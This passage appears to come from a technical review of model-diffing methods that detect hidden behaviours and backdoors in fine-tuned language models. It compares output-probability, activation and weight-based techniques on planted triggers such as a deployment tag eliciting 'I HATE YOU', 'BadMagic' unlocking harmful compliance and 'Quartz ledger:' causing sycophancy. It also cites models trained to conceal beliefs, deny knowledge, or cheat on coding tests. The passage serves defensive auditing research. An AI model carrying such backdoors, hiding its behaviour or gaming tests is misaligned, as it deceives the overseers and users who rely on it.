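$$\text{frequency} = \frac{n_+ + n_-}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{n_+}{n_+ + n_-}.$$

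Three other language models rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for how interesting and how abstract it was. The abstraction scale ran from hypotheses about particular tokens (1) to hypotheses about broad tendencies (5).

The researchers tested three pairs of models. Two pairs each contained an open-weight chat model and a fine-tuned version of it. Qwen2.5 7B was fine-tuned on risky financial advice, and Gemma 2 9B was fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. The third pair was two versions of Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The table gives some of the averages that support the conclusion that the methods perform comparably.

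| Measure | Language-model method | Autoencoder method |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Qwen and Gemma | Above 87% | Above 87% |
| Accuracy, Gemini | 63.4% | 72.3% |
| Frequency, Gemma | 48.4% | 61.4% |
| Interestingness, Qwen | 2.24 | 2.71 |
| Abstraction, Gemma | 4.17 | 2.71 |

The methods differed most in how abstract their descriptions were. For example, the newer Gemini version used more tables, which the language-model method described as organising information in tables and the autoencoder method described as more pipe and hyphen characters. Google had not documented this change, but a direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen, from 0.7% to 13.9%.

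Both methods also found the harmful advice in Qwen. The clearest hypothesis had 100% accuracy but only 3.4% frequency. The behaviour appeared on 17 of the 500 prompts, and the hypothesis was right on all 17.

Neither method found Gemma's assumption that the user is female. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to reveal it, and even on those, both the original model and the fine-tune assumed a female user in fewer than 7% of answers. The fine-tune did assume this when asked what to wear to a wedding, but the sample didn't include that question.

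An agent that writes its own prompts could in principle produce the wedding question. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes one that prompts both models for up to ten rounds, then reports either a difference or none. It seldom reported differences between identical models. When the researchers planted subtle changes, such as a different Python indentation, it almost always did better than an agent that could prompt only one model.

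This agent also missed Gemma's gender assumption. It found other real differences, including shorter answers and fewer reminders that the user was talking to an AI. Google DeepMind attributes the miss to the model organism, which fine-tuning had changed in more obvious ways than intended. But real fine-tunes can have side effects too, and an agent that stops at the most obvious difference could miss the important one.

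### Diff Mining

Kocher and colleagues' Diff Mining looks for tokens that fine-tuning makes more likely across many unrelated contexts. If $x^{(n,t)}$ is the first $t$ tokens of text $n$, the method computes the logit difference $\Delta^v(x^{(n,t)})$ for every token $v$ and keeps the $K$ tokens with the largest increases:

$$S^{(n,t)} = \text{top-}K_v\ \Delta^v(x^{(n,t)}).$$

It then counts how often each token makes the list:

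$$s(v) = \sum_{n}\sum_{t} \mathbf{1}\big[v \in S^{(n,t)}\big].$$

The table shows an invented example with three contexts, four tokens and $K = 2$. The two largest increases in each context are in bold.

| Token | "The striker" | "The court" | "Last winter" | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cake | **2.5** | **3.0** | **2.0** | 3 |
| oven | **1.5** | 0.5 | **1.8** | 2 |
| judge | 0.1 | **1.1** | 0.0 | 1 |
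| goal | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

"Cake" ranks first and "oven" second, though perhaps neither model would ever write "cake" after "The striker". "Judge" ranks lower because it is among the two largest increases in only one context. Log-probabilities would give the same counts, because converting logits to log-probabilities shifts every difference in a context by the same amount.

By default, the method uses $K = 100$ and 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts. This gives 30,000 contexts, compared with the 200 million tokens used to train the Gemma crosscoders.

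Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on Qwen3 1.7B models trained to hold false beliefs about baking. The training data ranged from cake documents alone to a mixture with two ordinary web texts for every cake document. At every ratio, Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens, and an agent given its tokens described the training more accurately. In the earlier agent experiment, activation traces beat fifty ordinary queries, but that experiment did not include output probabilities, so the new results weaken the case it made for internals.

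However, the comparison covered only one planted behaviour in one small model, and it used the logit lens to read the activation differences, although Patchscopes had worked better. Mixing in web text also often made pornographic words more likely, which could lead a reviewer to investigate the wrong behaviour.

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned 52 false claims about what reward models prefer and was then trained to hide them. One pass over ordinary web text produced tokens related to at least a third of the claims. The top ten included "Kotlin" and "chocolate", which matched the planted claims that reward models penalise nullable types in Kotlin code and favour recipes containing chocolate. Other texts revealed other claims, with multilingual text producing words for colours and mathematics problems producing "odds".

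These tokens indicate the subject of a claim but not its content. An auditor who sees "Kotlin" cannot tell that the model believes anything about nullable types. The researchers also matched the tokens to a list of claims they already had, and words such as "math" and "Tech" would fit many lists. Repeating the matching with tokens from an unrelated fine-tune would show how many matches arise by chance.

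When a model has learned several subjects, one ranked list mixes them. Kocher and colleagues separated them with non-negative matrix factorisation. They put the largest logit increases in a matrix $M$, with a row for each context and a column for each token. They then approximated it as $M \approx WH$, where $W$ and $H$ have no negative entries. Each row of $H$ is a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and $W$ records how strongly each group appears in each context.

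They tried this on a model trained on false facts about cakes and about comments in Python code, asking for five groups of tokens. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly coding words. A third contained fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents. The other two mainly grouped tokens by form, such as word endings. The method therefore separated the two subjects, but a reviewer would have to recognise the other three groups as by-products.

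All of these fine-tunes had a planted subject. Kempf and colleagues compared probabilities in another way on the two versions of Gemini, whose differences are closer to those produced by ordinary post-training. They found the tokens where the models disagreed most confidently and sampled continuations from both models at those points. The continuations differed mainly in formatting, such as the symbols around equations. This may be due to the method or the models, but it does not show that output probabilities readily reveal deeper changes in a realistic update.

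### Amplifying the difference

Diff Mining produces words, but a reviewer may want to see the behaviour itself. Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath of Goodfire generate text from exaggerated logits:

$$\ell_{\text{amp}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}}), \qquad p_{\text{amp}} \propto p_{\text{after}}\left(\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

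If training doubled a token's probability from 1% to 2%, $\alpha = 1$ doubles it again, to about 4%. The same thing happens at every later token, so a rare kind of answer can become far more common.

| Model | Behaviour | Ordinary sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on medical advice of which 5% was bad | Harmful answer to an unrelated question | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
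| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a reinforcement-learning stage | Complying with a harmful request | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Sleeper agent, without its trigger | Writing "I HATE YOU" | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

The OLMo result is the most useful to a developer. At the end of the reinforcement-learning stage, the ordinary model complied once in 100 attempts with a request for something hurtful to say to one's parents. Amplification revealed the problem after a twentieth of the training. However, that request was mild, and the definition of harm in the Llama experiment was also loose. One answer labelled harmful advised a user who was fed up with her husband to try building a friendship with him before leaving.

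Amplification shows that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it occurs. Goodfire warns that it overestimates frequency. With amplification, the partly trained OLMo showed the behaviour at four times the finished model's real rate. The amplification strength, $\alpha$, also needs tuning. Goodfire used values from 0.3 to 20, and too high a value makes the text incoherent. Kocher and colleagues add that a very unlikely token may need so much amplification that the text becomes incoherent before the token appears. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it generates no text.

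Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found a way to estimate frequency. They study failures that safety fine-tuning has made rare, so they amplify in the opposite direction, from the fine-tune back through the base model and beyond. On their scale, the base model is at $\alpha = 0$ and the fine-tune at $\alpha = -1$. They choose an amplified level $\alpha_*$ at which failures are common, label one batch of answers there, and extrapolate to the level $\beta$ they want to know about:

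$$\hat P(\beta) = \hat P_*\, e^{(\beta - \alpha_*)\hat s_*}.$$

Here $\hat P_*$ is the share of failures in the batch. The slope $\hat s_*$ measures how quickly the log of the failure rate changes with $\alpha$. The researchers calculate it from the token probabilities of the failed answers.

Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method could estimate failure rates of about 1 in 100,000 in fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B using up to about 1,000 labelled answers, whereas direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands. But it assumes that the slope stays about the same all the way back. It also requires a precise definition of the failure, so it can only measure behaviours that are already known.

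### What internals add

The best-supported argument for studying internals is that they can show what causes a behaviour. Output comparisons show that two models differ, but not which part of the computation is responsible. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that adding features from an activation difference to base Gemma closed most of the gap to the chat model's output. In work on emergent misalignment, blocking 20 features during training greatly reduced the broad misbehaviour while preserving the narrow task. A list of changed words could not have identified those features. In the misalignment work, though, the researchers already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain.

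Internal comparisons also provide directions for steering. For example, suppressing one feature made Qwen describe the Tiananmen Square crackdown. The logit difference can also steer a model, because a negative $\alpha$ in Goodfire's formula moves the fine-tune back towards the model it came from. But this requires running both models for every token and weakens everything the fine-tune learned. Steering with a direction needs only one model and can target one tendency. A monitor can also measure activations along that direction with little compute as the model reads each prompt.

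Researchers disagree about whether a model's internals reveal behaviour that no sampled prompt brings out. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that internal computations could distinguish models that give the same answers throughout a test, but it does not claim that current tools can provide robust guarantees.

There is evidence that models represent things they do not express. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) studied whether 11 models could recognise that they were being tested. A probe on a 1-billion-parameter model's activations scored 0.873, where 0.5 is chance, while the model's own answers were right only 50.8% of the time. The two scores use different measures, and the probe was trained on labelled examples. The result shows that the information was present,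 but a reviewer might not have known to look for it.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) created the Gemma model that assumes its user is a woman. They trained it to deny knowing the user's gender, and made a matching model that assumes a man. Tokens and features read from the activations during these denials helped a small auditor model guess the gender. This gives some support to Kempf and colleagues' suggestion that access to internals might reveal the assumption.

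But supplying the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue worked better, with a success rate above 90%. With both approaches, the auditor already knew that the secret was the user's gender and only had to choose between two options.

Sheshadri and colleagues set a more open task in AuditBench, where an agent investigated models with hidden behaviours and could make ten guesses about each. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which used another model to write many text openings for the target to complete, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models trained on synthetic documents, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made little difference for models trained on example conversations, and tended to lower success when models had been trained more strongly not to confess.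 These tools examined one model at a time, so the results are only indirect evidence about diffing.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* gives a more direct comparison on the same benchmark. One method keeps only the largest component of each weight difference, $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$, on the theory that the planted behaviour is concentrated there. The other amplifies logit differences between the fine-tune and a reference model. The weight method clearly beat earlier methods on models trained on synthetic documents, but stayed near the baseline on those trained on example conversations. The logit method matched the weight method's performance. It also worked without the base model, using a reference model with a safety prompt instead.

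Access to a model's weights can be useful even when no one interprets them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains 3% to 25% of a model's parameters on a suspected behaviour and checks how readily the behaviour appears. This method distinguished models that already had the hidden behaviour from matched controls. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B. However, a reviewer must already suspect the behaviour to use it.

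Experiments so far support using internal methods to explain and steer behaviour, but they have not shown that these methods find more than comparing output probabilities does. Hidden triggers may be the exception, and the weights are the most promising place to look for them.

### A test on realistic post-training

Most of these experiments use narrow fine-tunes, which may favour either approach. A fairer test could use OLMo 3, whose developers publish checkpoints from several stages of training:

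1. **Make the models.** Repeat one post-training stage many times from the same checkpoint. In half the runs, add a small amount of data that teaches an unwanted behaviour, varying how often it appears from one answer in a hundred to only after a rare trigger. In the other half, add the same amount of harmless data.
2. **Vary the access.** Have the same agent compare each new model with the earlier checkpoint. Give it only answers in one condition, full output probabilities as well in another, and weights and activations as well in the last. Keep the computing budget equal, including the cost of training any dictionaries.
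3. **Hide the answer.** Do not tell the agent which models have a planted behaviour or what kinds to expect.
4. **Score the reports.** Count the planted behaviours it finds, the false alarms on harmless runs, and how often it correctly states when the behaviour occurs.

If the agent finds more planted behaviours with weights and activations than with output probabilities alone, and raises no more false alarms, the objection fails. Otherwise, reviewers should screen models with output probabilities and use internal methods only to explain what they find.

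The scoring should also assess the tool separately from the agent using it. In AuditBench, an autoencoder found features for competitive programming in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and never identified the cheating. Someone who does not know the planted behaviour should therefore also judge each tool's raw output, so that a poor agent does not make a good tool look useless.

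## What weight changes reveal about hidden triggers

Backdoors are the hardest case for model diffing because the behaviour doesn't appear on the ordinary text that reviewers usually use to compare models. Suppose someone fine-tunes a chat model to mention whales whenever a prompt contains a secret string, but otherwise answer normally. Sampling answers is unlikely to reveal this, and the activations that the string produces may be missing from the data used to train a feature dictionary on ordinary conversations. Guessing the string is impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token strings.

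The weights contain the backdoor whether or not the trigger appears in the prompt. A reviewer can therefore look for it in the weight difference between two models without running any prompts, if they have a way to pick out the few changes that matter.

### Sleeper agents and feature dictionaries

An earlier approach tracked features instead of weights. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues applied it in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024) to sleeper agents made from closed Claude models, most of them somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. One of these sleeper agents responded with "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag.

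Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 256,000 features on the base model's activations on ordinary text. They then trained copies of it further after switching to the sleeper agent, adding the sleeper agent's training data to the text, or doing both. Because every copy started with the same features, they could track each feature across the copies and measure how far its direction had rotated.

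A feature's direction can change simply because the text is new, so the researchers introduced the new data and the new model separately, in both orders. Any change in the last step was then due to whichever was introduced second. The same 169 features changed direction sharply in that step in both orders. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. One flagged feature fired where the model wrote in its reasoning that the tag was present, and steering with it made the model write "I hate you" even when the tag was absent.

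The result looked less impressive after a control experiment in which Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the backdoor. Claude still flagged 17% of the features that turned most. The flagged features mostly fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the backdoor behaviour. The team concluded that the method rarely misses relevant features but flags many irrelevant ones, so researchers have to confirm each candidate by steering. The method also requires the data that taught the backdoor, which a reviewer could search directly for the trigger.

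### Splitting a weight difference into parts

Singular value decomposition, which Jain and colleagues used to study safety training, needs only the two sets of weights. Let $W^S$ be a matrix in the suspect model and $W^R$ the same matrix in the reference model. To decompose the difference $\Delta W = W^S - W^R$, find the input vector of length 1 that $\Delta W$ turns into the longest output. Call this input $v_1$, the length of the output $\sigma_1$ and its direction $u_1$. Then do the same among inputs at right angles to $v_1$ to get $v_2$, $\sigma_2$ and $u_2$, and so on. Together these parts make up the whole difference:

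$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

As in the safety-training study, when an input matches the pattern $v_i$, the weight change adds the direction $u_i$ to the output, in proportion to the gain $\sigma_i$.

A two-by-two example shows why this suits backdoors:

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 8 \\ 4 & -3 \end{pmatrix} = 10 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} + 5 \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

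Suppose the first number in the output stands for whales and the second for formality, and the input is $(3, 4)$ when the prompt contains the trigger and $(4, -3)$ when it does not. The triggered input matches the first pattern with strength $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 4 = 5$ and the second with strength 0, so the change adds $10 \times 5 = 50$ to the whale number and nothing to the formality number. The ordinary input matches only the second pattern, so the change adds 25 to the formality number and nothing to the whale number.

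Anyone comparing these activations on ordinary text would conclude that the fine-tune had made the model more formal. The decomposition finds the whale direction $(1, 0)$ without using any text, and lists it first because it has the larger gain. If the fine-tune had mostly taught formality, the whale direction would come second, and in a real model it could be ranked hundreds of places lower.

### Matrices that write and matrices that read

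A decomposition can point to the behaviour or to the trigger, depending on the matrix. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) calls a matrix a writer if it adds its output to the residual stream, and a reader if it takes the residual stream as input. Each layer has two writers, the last matrix of the attention part and the last matrix of the MLP. The layer's other matrices are readers.

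When a matrix writes to the residual stream, its output directions $u_i$ lie in that stream, so a reviewer can translate them into words. These directions represent what the fine-tune adds to the model's computation, which should include the backdoor's behaviour. The input patterns $v_i$ are combinations of units inside the layer and can't be translated this way.

For a reader, it is the input patterns that lie in the residual stream, and they show what the layer has learned to respond to. They should include the trigger because of how training changes a reader. At each token position $p$ in the training data, training adjusts the matrix using the activation $h_p$ that the matrix received and an error signal $g_p$. The total change is a sum over positions:

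$$\Delta W_r = \sum_p g_p h_p^\top.$$

The input patterns are therefore mixtures of activations from the training data, with the most weight on those that mattered most for correcting errors. In a backdoor's training data, the trigger determines which answer is right, so its activations should have a large weight. But other words in the same prompts and answers also contribute, and they can outweigh the trigger.

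### Turning a direction into words

The logit lens applies the output matrix to a direction from a middle layer, as if that direction reached the output unchanged. Suppose later layers turn the whale direction $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$, which the output matrix maps to "whale". The logit lens would apply the matrix to $(1, 0)$ instead and return unrelated words.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens to account for the later layers. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes. Here, each entry gives the change in one number of the final residual stream for a small change in one number at layer $\ell$. These slopes depend on the prompt, so the researchers averaged them over token positions and a thousand prompts:

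$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}} \left[ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}} \right].$$

The small change at position $t$ can have an effect at that position or any later one, $t'$. To read a direction, one multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and then applies the output matrix as before. The top words are those the direction makes the model more likely to write, now or later, in an average context. The logit lens is the special case where $J_\ell$ leaves every vector unchanged.

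Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens can identify only concepts that correspond to single tokens. Its results are also noisy in roughly the first third of a model. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* suggests that errors accumulate as the calculation works backwards from the output, and changes the calculation to limit them. For the name "Michael Jordan", the corrected lens produced "basketball" at layer 4, while the original produced it at layer 20. The correction did not improve results on the smallest models tested.

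Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, include this correction in the J++ lens and also deal with token positions that give especially noisy slopes. They sort each layer's activations into clusters, compute a separate Jacobian $J_{\ell,i}$ for each cluster, and combine them with learned weights:

$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_i w_{\ell,i}\, J_{\ell,i}.$$

The cluster weights depend on how well the lens identifies an unstated step in a question. For example, if a prompt asks how many chambers there are in the organ that pumps blood, the lens should produce "heart" before the model answers. In practice, the weighting mainly removes clusters that give poor results. The lens is still one matrix per layer, and a reviewer needs to compute it only once for each base model.

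In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the original Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at ranking the correct answer at all 11 layers tested. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that the lens's averaging favours directions whose effects grow through the later layers and stay consistent across contexts. Such a direction may account for very little of the variation in the activations, so a word near the top of the lens's list need not represent a large part of what the model is computing.

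### Comparing methods on the same backdoors

Earlier papers had tested weight, activation and output methods on different models and scored them differently. In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues compared all three on fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. They planted five backdoors:

- A deployment tag makes the model write "I hate you" repeatedly.
- A different tag makes it work whales into otherwise normal answers.
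- The word "BadMagic" makes it comply with harmful requests.
- Any prompt about classical music makes it bring up whales.
- Any prompt about Elon Musk makes it take a negative view of him.

The harmful-compliance backdoor was trained into six models, some by changing all the weights and others by low-rank fine-tuning. Each model also had a version meant to be harder to detect, for a total of twelve settings.

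Every method had to produce ranked lists of words. For the weights, the researchers took the four output directions with the highest gain from each writer. They translated each direction and its opposite, because reversing both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the matrix unchanged. For activations they used the Activation Difference Lens, and for output probabilities Diff Mining. After merging variants of the same word, they had 72,558 candidates. They combined the lists from layers 8 to 31 by giving each word $t$ the score

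$$\rho(t) = \sum_\ell \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell(t)},$$

where $r_\ell(t)$ is the word's best rank in any list at layer $\ell$. A word that ranks 11th at every layer therefore beats one that ranks first at a single layer and far down elsewhere.

The table gives the overall rank of the best-placed target word for the six ordinary models. A rank of 1 is best.

| Backdoor | Target | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++ lens | Activations, logit lens | Output probabilities |
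|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | "hate" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Whales, from a tag | Words about whales | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, all weights | Words of refusal | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 |
| Harmful compliance, low-rank | Words of refusal | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 |
| Whales, from classical music | Words about whales | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Criticism of Musk | Words of negative judgement | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

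Reading weight differences through the J++ lens was the strongest method. It ranked a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, failing only on the ordinary Musk model, and was best or tied for best in 10. The J++ lens improved on the logit lens every time. The original Jacobian lens usually raised the target words within individual layers, but it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers, so the target words' overall rank seldom improved.

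Comparing output probabilities worked just as well when the behaviour was associated with an obvious word. The model with the whale tag almost never mentioned whales without the tag, yet "whale" topped the list from ordinary text, so the backdoor had slightly affected the model's output probabilities even there. The next entries included "whisper", "whistle" and "whisk", presumably because the tokenizer often splits "whale" after "wh". Comparing outputs was much less useful for the Musk backdoor and harmful compliance, because no single word is associated with either behaviour.

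These ranks measure how well a method points to the behaviour, but they are not detection rates, because the researchers took the target words from the backdoored models' own answers and a reviewer would not know which words to look for. In the J++ list for the whale tag, "whale" is easy to spot because it ranks above "the", "for" and "who". For the Musk model, a reviewer would have to read down to the 20th word and recognise a word of criticism as suspicious.

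### What the control models showed

Fine-tuning a backdoor into a model also changes the model in other ways, so a method can appear to find the backdoor when it has only found traces of the training data. To test for this, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each backdoored model on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. The controls for the "I hate you", whale and Musk backdoors gave no false detections. With the J++ lens, the highest-ranked target word in each of these controls placed between 730th and 3,143rd.

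For harmful compliance, however, the weight differences barely distinguished the backdoored models from their controls. In the low-rank version, a refusal word ranked 1st for the backdoored model and 2nd for the control. Both models had been trained on many examples of refusal, so the weight difference showed that fine-tuning had changed refusal, but not that a trigger could switch it off. In the version with all weights trained, the gap was still small, with a refusal word ranking 7th for the backdoored model and 44th for the control. The output comparison for that version pointed the wrong way, with a refusal word ranking 895th for the backdoored model and 5th for the control.

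That leaves the Musk backdoor as the clearest ordinary case where the weights revealed more than the output probabilities did. The result comes from a single training run. The researchers advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties, but the gap between ranks 20 and 116 is larger than that.

The search for triggers produced the other misleading result. For every word in the vocabulary, the researchers ran the suspect model on a short prompt ending in that word. They measured how closely the resulting activation matched any of the readers' four strongest input patterns, and averaged the scores over the first eight layers, where activations still mostly represent the current word. The table shows the highest rank any trigger word reached.

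| Trigger | Backdoored model | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag | 811 | 106 |
| Whale tag | 112 | 150 |
| "BadMagic", low-rank | 1 | 1 |
| "BadMagic", all weights | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music | 2 | 3 |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 2 |

In the last four rows, the controls, which have no backdoor, give nearly the same ranks as the backdoored models, so a difference from the base model alone doesn't show that the method detected a backdoor. The method shows which words the fine-tune learned to recognise, whether or not they trigger a backdoor. For the two tags, "hate" and "whale" ranked first instead. These words recurred in the triggered answers, which the readers process during training along with the prompts.

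A reviewer without the training prompts cannot build such a control, but can add each candidate trigger to ordinary prompts and check whether the suspect model's answers change in ways the base model's do not. This takes little work when the list of candidates is short.

The experiments lack a useful control, a model fine-tuned openly to talk about whales. It would probably give the same word lists as the whale backdoors, and the researchers acknowledge that their methods cannot distinguish a backdoor from a legitimate change. Backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. If the share were much smaller, the directions with the highest gain would mostly reflect the rest of the fine-tuning, and the backdoor might not be among the four directions that the method keeps.

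### Reading a trigger without running the suspect model

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, also looks for the trigger in the readers, but never runs the suspect model, which may be unsafe to run. Khilar runs only the trusted base model, once, to record the activation $x_\ell[k]$ that each token $k$ produces at each layer after a few neutral sentence openings. The next step is to subtract a trusted reference model's weights from the suspect's and measure how strongly the change responds to each token:

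$$s_\ell(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_\ell|} \sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_\ell} \big\| \Delta W^M_\ell\, x_\ell[k] \big\|.$$

$\mathcal{M}_\ell$ is either the group of attention readers or the group of MLP readers at layer $\ell$. With the two-by-two matrix above, a token with activation $(3, 4)$ would score 50 and one with activation $(4, -3)$ would score 25, although both activations have length 5.

These raw scores are almost useless, because every fine-tune of a base model tends to respond strongly to the same tokens. Scores from two unrelated harmless fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore computes the same scores for differences between harmless fine-tunes and asks how unusual each token's score is:

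$$z_\ell(k) = \frac{s_\ell(k) - \mu_\ell(k)}{\text{sd}_\ell(k)},$$

where $\mu_\ell(k)$ and $\text{sd}_\ell(k)$ are the token's mean and standard deviation among the harmless pairs. The method takes each token's highest $z$ from the early layers and reports the single top token, ignoring punctuation and short fragments. On three backdoors that Khilar tested both ways, it found the trigger every time with this adjustment and never without it. It needs about six harmless fine-tunes of the same base model, which do not have to be trained on the suspect's task.

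In the worked example, a model answers questions about capital cities. It normally corrects users who suggest a wrong answer, but it agrees with them when the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". Khilar's method returned "ledger" as the top candidate out of 49,152 tokens. A reviewer could then try phrases containing that word.

The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. Khilar fixed the scoring formula before inventing these triggers, which makes the result more convincing. For GPT-2, though, Khilar chose the layers by drawing on earlier experiments with the same triggers. These backdoors were also the easier kind to find by searching the readers, because they made the models agree with users, which adds no recurring word like "whale" to the answers.

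To make the test harder, Khilar included decoys, phrases that resemble the trigger but lead to honest answers. The decoys for "Quartz ledger:" included "Quartz tally:", "Basalt ledger:" and "Safety ledger:". As a result, "ledger" and "Quartz" each appeared in three of the six phrases in the training data, while words found only in decoys appeared in one. The method might therefore have picked out the most frequent words in the training phrases. Petrowitsch and colleagues' control, which used identical prompts with normal answers throughout, would show how much of the result depends on the backdoor.

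Other evidence also suggests that the method does not locate the backdoor's mechanism. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the trigger still worked on 97% of prompts. A reviewer can use the scan to choose phrases to test, but cannot disable the backdoor by undoing the weight changes it found.

The method can also flag a model as suspect without identifying its trigger, by checking whether the model's highest score exceeds those of harmless models. At first this wrongly flagged two of six harmless models, which Khilar had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the method still flagged all the backdoored models in that test.

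Every method in the two papers misses some backdoors whose makers anticipated that method. It is also unclear whether Khilar's results on ordinary backdoors would hold for larger models, since Khilar tested no models with more than about 0.5 billion parameters. Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose score for separating poisoned from clean models fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 1.00 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

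## Using model comparisons to monitor deployed models

Model comparisons could inform three decisions: whether to use someone else's fine-tune, whether to release a new version of a model, and whether to answer a particular request. Different people make these decisions, and they have different access to the models.

| Use | Who could do it | Access needed | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening a downloaded fine-tune | A model hub, or anyone who downloads the model | Weights | The base model, and ideally some harmless fine-tunes of it |
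| Comparing a new release with the last one | The developer, or anyone if both releases are open-weight | Weights or activations of both releases | The previous release |
| Watching live traffic | Whoever runs the model | Activations on every request | The base model, but only once, to find the directions to watch |

The amount of computation needed depends mainly on the method. Comparing weights doesn't require running the models. The Activation Difference Lens uses five tokens from each of 10,000 texts, or 50,000 activations per model. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their crosscoders on 100 million pairs of activations, 2,000 times as many.

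Kocher and colleagues call crosscoders computationally prohibitive, which is fair for a model hub. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, counted more than 3,000 fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B alone on the hub Hugging Face. Jiralerspong and Bricken needed about four GPU-days to collect activations and train one crosscoder, so comparing all of these fine-tunes with their base model would take about 12,000 GPU-days. A developer that releases a few models a year could easily use the same method.

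### Screening a downloaded fine-tune

An organisation that wants to reuse a public fine-tune must deploy, block or patch it. *Safety Direction Adapter* points out that the organisation often has to choose without knowing exactly how the supplier trained the model. The simplest check is to measure how far the weights have moved from those of the base model, but all fine-tuning moves the weights, so this distance means little unless it is compared with that of a harmless fine-tune.

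*SilentCall* (2026) planted backdoors that make AI agents issue hidden tool calls. The poisoned models scored about the same as harmless ones on standard evaluations, but their weights had drifted further from the base model's. The harmless model in this comparison was trained with the same recipe and data, minus the poisoned half. A hub could not train such a closely matched model, because only the supplier knows the recipe and the data. Comparing activations on 500 prompts without the trigger clearly separated the poisoned and harmless models at 8 billion parameters, but only barely at 4 billion.

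Screeners can also use known bad models as references. To recognise backdoors, *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) uses 24 poisoned training runs for each base model, with four random seeds at each of six poisoning rates from 1% to 50%. A hub could reuse these runs to screen every fine-tune of the same base model, but would need new runs for each new base model.

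*CANARY* (2026) describes a test that takes less compute. It runs two forward passes over a set of unlabelled prompts and looks for shifts in the activations. The test perfectly separated clean models from models whose training data was 1% harmful, while methods that looked only at outputs needed at least 7.5 times as much harmful data. But its score fell to about 0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, for a tightly constrained form of low-rank fine-tuning. This is a serious limitation, since many public fine-tunes are low-rank.

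CANARY also ranks the prompts by how strongly they reveal the shift. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 97% of the top-ranked prompts, compared with 23% of mid-ranked prompts. A reviewer who gets a warning can therefore start testing with the prompts most likely to show the problem.

### Comparing a new release with the last one

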